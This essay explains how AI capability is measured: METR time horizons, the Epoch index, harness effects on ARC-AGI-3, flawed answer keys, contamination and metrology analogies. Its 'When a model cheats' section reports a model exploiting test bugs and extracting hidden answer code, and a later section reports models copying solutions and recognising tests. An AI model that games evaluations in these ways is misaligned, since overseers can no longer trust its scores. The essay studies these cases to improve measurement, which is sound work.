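METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours, the square root of one times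 four. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon and α is the slope. σ is the logistic curve, as in the Epoch index. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people.

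When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50 per cent. If the slope is 1 (with natural logarithms), the odds of success are simply h divided by t. For a model with a two-hour horizon, this gives:

| Time the task takes people | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | even | 50% |
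| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Here it is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. A steeper slope would bring the two horizons closer together.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks about as long as its time horizon, even if it averages 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

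### From two seconds to a working week

METR's measurements go back to 2019. The values for the three oldest models come from an earlier version of the suite:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
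| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The recent values are much less certain than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for the model. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a fit that discourages extreme values, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

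The intervals are wide because METR ran short of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Similarly, a thermometer whose marks stop at 50 degrees can show only that boiling water is hotter than 50.

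On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The value for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, from the news site The Information.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar. He points out that Mythos Preview had solved nearly everything in the suite only by that standard, and that a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't measure reliability. He is right that the bar is low, since the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was only about four hours. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard shortens the horizons without slowing their growth much. A 99%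 horizon would be much harder to measure. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent and would seem to have no 99% horizon.

A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When a critic edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25 per cent. This happens because failures on short tasks make the fitted curve less steep, so it falls to 50 per cent success at a longer task length. Giving all the models the same slope largely removes this problem, because one model's failures on short tasks then have little effect on the slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a common slope also predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures.

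### What minutes have in their favour

Epoch had to choose a zero and a unit for its index, but time already has both. If one model's horizon is twice another's, it is twice as long whether measured in seconds, hours or weeks. People who have never seen the test can also make sense of the number. A manager can picture a two-hour programming job, but not 150 points on an index.

The time experts take on a task also strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, according to METR's announcement of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The announcement suggests this is because models often have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Like the Lexile formula for texts, expert times let testers estimate a task's difficulty before any model has tried it.

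The rate of growth is fairly robust too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If METR had hired people who were twice as slow at everything, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

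A familiar unit also makes it easier to tell when a forecast is wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. If the reports about Astra are right, the longest horizon was near the top of her range by November.

### Whose minutes?

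The length of a task depends on who does it. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the surrounding project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours may therefore take one hour for someone who wrote the program.

A constant factor of ten would not change the doubling time, but the factor may not be constant. Suppose insiders are no faster than outsiders on a one-minute task but ten times as fast on one that takes outsiders 1,000 minutes. If the best models took 40 months to get from the first task to the second, their horizon doubled about every four months by the outsiders' times. By the insiders' times, the same models went only from 1 minute to 100, so their horizon doubled about every six months. ErnestScribbler similarly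 worries that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, but couldn't test this with the public data.

METR's scale depends on the professionals whose times it uses, much as an early thermometer's scale depended on the liquid inside it. METR has no counterpart to Thomson's absolute scale, which didn't depend on any one substance.

Even with the workers fixed, equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty for the models. METR's formula assumes they are, because it uses log t for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t with a rising curve whose slope could vary, and fitted it to the results of 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

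The exact sizes of those steps again depend on the logistic curve, but the flat stretch doesn't, because models did almost as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones.

### Is a two-hour task twice as hard as a one-hour task?

Minutes measure time on a ratio scale because durations add. Two one-hour jobs, done one after the other, take two hours. Difficulty doesn't add in this way. METR says that a thousand separate one-hour problems aren't a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. It counts only work that can't easily be split, so it has to exclude tasks made by joining separate jobs end to end, which is the operation that justifies adding minutes.

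A critic illustrates the problem with two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If the horizon were an amount of capability, the 426 minutes gained in one version update would be a greater advance than the 293 minutes gained between the first computers and Opus 4.5.

This comparison isn't decisive, because Opus 4.6 is only about 25 minutes ahead at the bottom of its interval, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40 per cent as large as everything before it. But the problem arises with anything that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as there was before. This is easy to accept for bacteria in a dish, which we can count, but hard to believe of capability, because most people would say that the first model to write a working program was a bigger advance than many later updates.

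The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a model that would make minutes a more natural unit of capability. He treats the horizon as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. A two-hour task would then be twice a one-hour task in a useful sense, because the AI would face the same risk per minute for twice as many minutes.

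OpenAI's own figures don't fit a half-life very well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks twice as long, a half-life predicts 46 per cent of 46 per cent, or about 21 per cent, but OpenAI's estimate was 35. For March, the prediction would have been 5 per cent and the estimate was 13. Some long tasks are apparently easy all the way through, as would also be suggested by GPT-5's mixture of tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails.

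The critic proposes taking the logarithm of the time people need for a task. On this view, each equal step in difficulty multiplies that time by the same factor. A question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might take a good student an hour and an educated layperson weeks of study, but few people would say that the student has hundreds of times as much mathematical ability. If horizons lengthen exponentially and time rises exponentially with difficulty, the models' ability is rising at a steady rate.

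Research on how long people take to answer test questions gives this some support. Response times are roughly log-normal, so if a task typically takes an hour, about as many people need less than half an hour as need more than two hours. In a common statistical model, the logarithm of the time is the question's difficulty minus the person's ability, plus noise. Noise aside, a more able person therefore takes the same fraction of a less able person's time on every question. METR's repeated timings of individual tasks vary in much the same way.

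But log-normal times show only that factors describe the data well, not that equal factors are equal amounts of difficulty. Anyone can exponentiate both difficulty and ability, as Michell did with the Rasch model, and still predict exactly the same times. Physicists chose between Thomson's two temperature scales by looking at other laws of physics, but we don't yet have enough other laws about capability to make a similar choice.

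### One trend on two axes

A simple conversion turns the straight line of the Epoch index into the steep curve of METR's horizon, though the two seem to imply different futures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five index points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured.

Suppose a model has an index score of 140 and an 80% horizon of 10 minutes, and the best models then gain 14 index points a year, which is Epoch's estimate of the recent trend. Fourteen points are 2.8 doublings, so the horizon grows about sevenfold each year:

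| Year | Index | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 154 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 2 | 168 | 8 hours |
| 3 | 182 | 56 hours |

Both columns describe the same models, but on a graph the index makes a straight line and the horizon makes a curve that is almost flat at first and almost vertical at the end. If equal distances on the horizon's axis represent equal multiples instead of equal amounts, the horizon makes a straight line too.

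The speeds also match. A rise of 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. METR's estimates are around four months.

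The percentage of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen linearly, at a faster rate since 2024, while their horizon has risen exponentially, doubling with roughly every six extra percentage points. The percentage and the horizon are related this way because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the doublings, with about as many between one and two hours long as between two and four. If a suite instead had one task for each whole number of hours from 1 to 100, and a model completed every task up to its horizon, going from a horizon of 1 hour to 2 would add one task, while going from 32 to 64 would add 32. The percentage would then rise exponentially too.

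So "AI is improving exponentially" is true if it means that the length of self-contained software tasks models can complete half the time keeps doubling. This is a real finding about task length, which could have grown by an hour a year instead. METR reports that an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But it doesn't show that AI is becoming twice as good at regular intervals, which is how Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explained the graph to its readers.

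The choice of axis matters little for forecasting, because extending the trend line on either axis gives the same date for when AI will be able to do a given task. It does affect whether next year's progress looks steady or explosive.

### What is a longer horizon worth?

Another reason to keep minutes as they are is that they may track economic value. Employers pay for programming by the hour, so a model that can take over a two-hour job might be worth twice as much as one that can take over a one-hour job, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. If so, the economic usefulness of models would be growing exponentially.

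METR has also measured usefulness more directly, by studying how AI tools change the speed of software developers. It first estimated that the tools slowed developers by about 20 per cent, and later that they sped developers up by about 20 per cent, though the later estimate has many caveats. Over the same period, the longest horizons rose from about one hour to five. The shift from hindering developers to helping them is important, but it doesn't resemble a fivefold increase.

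Part of the explanation is the time it takes to instruct the model and check its work. Suppose a model completes half of the jobs that take a developer two hours, and she spends 30 minutes on each job writing instructions and checking the result. If she does the failed jobs herself, she spends an average of an hour and a half per job instead of two hours. A model with the same horizon would save her nothing if instructions and checking took an hour, and would slow her down if they took longer.

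Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Naam calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons converted from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If people who know their own projects are ten times as fast as METR's outsiders, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained.

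Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. But from March to October, success on the company's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent, so the odds of success nearly tripled. With a slope of 1, the horizon would also have nearly tripled, doubling every four or five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon depends mostly on short tasks, where failures may have little to do with length. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

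Judgement may be even harder to measure in minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An experienced researcher might need only a few minutes to see why a design is useless.

People's own estimates of their productivity are a poor substitute. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that during METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026, employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and speeding up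 one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that ratio also assumes that each index point represents the same increase in capability.

Money is at least a unit that people already use to compare unlike things. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. But this measures what the agents cost rather than what they achieved, so the rise doesn't show that they became 62 per cent more capable. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers come closer to measuring value, though people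 may overstate what they would give up when the choice is hypothetical.

Costs can also change far more than anyone would say capability has. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) reports that the price of one correct answer on a difficult science exam fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. A million correct answers would now cost $400 instead of $300,000, but the answers themselves would be no better than before.

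Small differences in ability can also be worth a great deal. A sprinter who is 1 per cent faster than her rivals may earn ten times as much in prizes and sponsorship. We know she is only 1 per cent faster because we can time her over 100 metres without looking at her income.

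## Do AI tests give the same reading twice?

AI tests are less consistent than a stopwatch, which gives almost the same time for a sprint whoever holds it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model and the games were the same, but the harness that managed the model's memory was different.

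Two temperature readings can disagree because a thermometer is cracked, or because one nurse left a good thermometer in place for five seconds and another for a minute. They can also disagree because one nurse measured under the tongue and the other on the forehead, in which case both readings may be right. AI tests can likewise be faulty, be run with different procedures, or measure different things, and each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy.

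### Repeating a test

Repeatability is how closely readings agree when the same tester measures the same thing in the same way. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 questions. It will average 50 points, but a typical run will be about 5 points off. If it instead always solves 40 questions, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on the remaining 20, it will still average 50, but a typical run will be only about 2 points off.

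Reproducibility is how closely readings agree when part of the measurement changes, such as the laboratory, the harness or the program that marks the answers. In one experiment, two AI judges marked five models' answers to the same 4,181 mathematics problems. Changing the judge altered the models' scores and even their ranking. People checked a sample of the disagreements and found that the same judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of them.

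A test's resolution, the smallest difference it can detect, depends partly on how many questions it has. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a test written by professional mathematicians, has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points. Two models that differ by less than that in ability may get identical scores. Luck also affects scores, so the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is larger than 2.3 points.

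Metrologists list such errors in an uncertainty budget, which records each possible source of error in a reading and its size. Independent random errors partly cancel, so metrologists combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root of the sum. For example, errors of 3 and 4 points give a combined error of 5 points rather than 7.

### A word list put to the test

Welty and colleagues made an early attempt to treat an AI benchmark this way in 2019. They chose WS353, a list of 353 word pairs cited in more than 1,500 papers. At least thirteen people had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. An AI system rated the same pairs, and its score was the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking based on people's average ratings.

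The averages hid a lot of disagreement. One person gave "precedent" and "antecedent" a 9.5 for similarity and another gave them 0. Welty and colleagues therefore took four systems from published work and scored each against the individual raters, one at a time. They also had new people rate the whole list, twice:

| System | Published score | Average score against single raters | Score with new raters | Score on second repeat |
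|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 | 0.748 | 0.670 |

CLEAR's inventors had presented the published scores as a significant improvement on the older systems. But a system's score typically varied by more than 0.1 between raters, more than the published gap between the best and worst systems. In a standard statistical test, none of the six pairs of systems differed by more than chance could explain. Welty and colleagues concluded that WS353 was not precise enough to distinguish the four systems.

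That conclusion may be too strong. The test treated each system's scores as if they came from a different group of people, but the same people rated the words for all four systems. A rater with odd opinions lowers every system's score. Comparing the systems rater by rater would remove this shared variation and might show that one is consistently a little better. The systems rank in the same order in every column of the table, which gives this some support.

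The scores themselves reproduced badly. On the second repeat, the best system scored lower than the worst had originally. Anyone who compared a new system's score from one set of raters with an old system's score from another would have learned very little. Part of the change came from events in the world rather than inconsistency among raters. "Arafat" and "peace" averaged 6.73 in the original ratings and 1.19 when the pair was rated again years later.

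To find the resolution of the list, Welty and colleagues showed people two pairs at a time and asked which was more similar. The answers matched the original ratings 95 per cent of the time only when the ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46 per cent of the differences between pairs are smaller than that. Ignoring these small differences didn't make the four systems look more alike, though the researchers had expected it to. When they scored the systems on the sizes of the gaps between pairs, rather than on the order of the pairs, CLEAR beat CLEAR+TSA. Which system was best therefore depended on whether they treated people's ratings as an ordinal or an interval scale.

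### One model with two memories

With ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from move to move, and it summarises long conversations instead of losing parts of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

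| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two well-known scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The run with the higher score also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. The table gives one figure per setting with no error range, so it is unclear whether low effort really scores worse than none in the Standard harness.

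OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

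Both harnesses work, so the problem is how to define what is being measured. ARC Prize wants a plain interface that treats every company's models alike, and it thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with one. OpenAI wants the test to match the way people use its products. If capability means what a system can do when properly set up, the score of 99.9 per cent is the better measure of Astra's capability at these games. But if each company supplies its own harness, the test compares whole products, and a weaker model may score higher because its harness is better.

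Many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, even though the scores came from different harnesses, Sol's from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the 92 points in the news reports.

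### When a model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

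METR scored the same attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the four tasks, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. A time horizon magnifies such differences because it depends heavily on METR's few long tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

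METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for an employer who wants to know how often the model will do a job as asked, but the score may understate the model's capability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming work it didn't do, although finding the loophole may have taken considerable skill. Excluding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but models may cheat most when the honest solution is hard.

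The test was part of the problem, because a task with no loopholes would not force anyone to choose a rule. The definition was also unclear, since "the length of task a model can complete" leaves open what counts as completing a task. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

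### An error budget for time horizons

In March 2026, METR (2026) published something close to an uncertainty budget for its time horizons. The main entries for the 50% horizons of recent models were:

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| The shape of the fitted curve | up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
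| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

METR's published intervals include only the first of these, but they are so wide that the other reasonable choices usually give a result inside them. Most of the other entries would lower the estimate, though, so we shouldn't expect them to cancel out like random errors. We also can't simply add them up, because correcting for one may also correct for part of another.

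METR calculates that four out of five individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some tasks therefore rank among the longest in a set only because the people who did them happened to be slow. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, which makes the horizons of the best models look too long.

### Tests that mark right answers wrong

Some AI benchmarks contain mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 per cent of the original 350. If the answer key was wrong for every one of those problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent.

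Such changes can also make old and new scores hard to compare. In April 2025, Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath and got about 10 per cent, far below the figure OpenAI had announced the previous December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that both the model and the set of problems may have changed in between. The failure was one of procedure, and recording the exact versions would have prevented much of the confusion.

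Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released the set of 500 in 2024, a more careful check than most benchmarks get. OpenAI later audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected any solution that didn't use a particular function name, even though the problem didn't mention it. Others checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

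Those roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the full set. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, which could easily have looked like a slowdown in AI.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Another auditor reviewed the whole set and put the share between 15 and 24 per cent. Even a test's error rate is uncertain, because reviewers disagree about when a vague instruction becomes unfair.

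### Questions the model has seen

A model's training text can include benchmark questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. Melting ice, by contrast, stays at 0 °C no matter how many times people have measured it.

Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new questions and 95 per cent of those it has seen. If a fifth of a test was in its training data, it will score 67 per cent. Another model with the same ability, trained on different text, may score 60 per cent. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because the first model has seen the same questions each time.

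OpenAI looked for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or specific wording for some of the problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible without inside knowledge. In one case, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

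A model can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Keeping questions secret reduces contamination but makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath's problems are nearly all private, so outsiders had little chance to notice the errors in them. Testers can instead check for contamination by comparing scores on public and private questions, though the result may be ambiguous. When METR removed its public tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. Most of the drop came from a handful of tasks about optimizing a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 also does well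 on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Test problems often have clues that ordinary requests lack, such as a neatly prepared set of files and an automatic marking program. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If recognising a test makes a model try less hard or follow rules more carefully, every repeat may give the same misleading result. Comparing its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use could reveal this, but METR thinks outside testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so properly.

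### What is the test a test of?

Even a benchmark with a correct answer key and questions the model hasn't seen may not measure the ability it is meant to measure (a lack of construct validity). In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to judge how well each supported the claims made for it. Many gave vague or disputed definitions of the ability they were supposed to measure. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

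The review covered published papers, so it shows what benchmark designers reported, not how accurate each score was. A designer might have chosen good questions without explaining why. But without a stated definition of the ability being tested, other researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of that ability or a badly chosen question.

### Who keeps the standard?

Official bodies have begun to work on these problems. The *Singapore Consensus* drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The contributors, who included staff of several governments' AI institutes and of LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, recommended secure arrangements in which testers can't see a model's parameters and developers can't see which tests are run. Hiding the tests from developers would make contamination less likely. But the document is a list of research priorities,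 not a standard that a laboratory could follow.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks. Britain's National Physical Laboratory studies how to state the uncertainty of machine-learning results. National AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and have since tested some of the same models together. This work resembles that of the Royal Society's committee of 1776, which told thermometer makers how to boil water, except that the committee could use an existing physical phenomenon, while AI testers have to invent their tests.

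AI testing has no fixed reference point like the boiling point of water, so no laboratory can trace a benchmark score back to a recognised standard. Independence is also a problem. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

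A frozen model could serve as a partial standard, because anyone can store a copy of a model whose parameters are public and run it again years later. Suppose a new model scores 60 per cent on a benchmark in one laboratory and 70 in another. If the frozen model scores 50 in the first laboratory and 60 in the second, the difference probably comes from the laboratories' methods. The correction wouldn't be exact, because a change of harness can help one model much more than another. The frozen model would also stop being useful once tests became so hard that it failed every question. Laboratories would then need a series of frozen models, each tested alongside the next while both could still solve some of the problems.

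## Can people, animals and machines be placed on the same scale?

Laboratories could also use people as their standard. News reports already do this when they call a system "human-level", but the meaning depends on which people the system is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* reports that experts in the relevant field average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions. Most other people would do little better than guess. A model that scores 50 per cent is therefore below the level of experts but far above that of most people.

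### A test for bats

Choosing a standard is even harder when the test-takers aren't all people. Gamez (2021) notes that modern intelligence tests consist mostly of verbal reasoning, spatial manipulation and mathematics. Suppose a test instead consisted of catching moths in a dark forest by listening for echoes. Klee argues in *Can an AI ever be as intelligent as a bat?* that a person with a bat's voice and ears would still fail, because the task requires mental skills that people lack. If we set the average bat's score at 100, as publishers do with the average person's IQ, every human would be at the bottom of the scale, and the test couldn't distinguish a physicist from a toddler.

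A human test can also overstate a machine's ability. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a short program that got roughly average human scores on several IQ tests, although it could do almost nothing else. IQ often predicts success in school and work for people in rich countries, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that we can't assume this for AI, because its abilities don't go together the way people's do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test may be valid for people but not for a system that can memorise vast amounts of text or exploit shortcuts.

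Human tests can also make machines look worse than they are. Language models learn to give full explanations, but many human tests expect a single word or number. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models could give good answers and still get zero under exact-match scoring. For example, if the expected answer is "9", a model that writes "the next number is 9, because the series goes up by two" gets no credit.

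### What animals do on the same tasks

Psychologists who study animals have had this problem for much longer. Gibbons once seemed slow-witted compared with other apes because they rarely pulled in a string with food tied to the end. The experimenters had laid the strings on a flat surface, where gibbons have trouble picking things up because their long fingers are suited to swinging from branches. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings off the surface in 1967, the gibbons pulled them in.

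Even when the apparatus suits every species, how the species rank can depend on the type of problem. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children did about twice as well. Critics replied that the children may have had an advantage because the testers were human.

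A larger project compared 36 species on two tests of self-control. In one, the animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. Species with bigger brains generally did better. But two years later, other researchers found that ravens did as well as great apes on the tube test, though their brains are a small fraction of the size. Researchers have used absolute brain size, relative brain size, brain organisation and neuron density to predict where intelligence will appear, according to Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder*.

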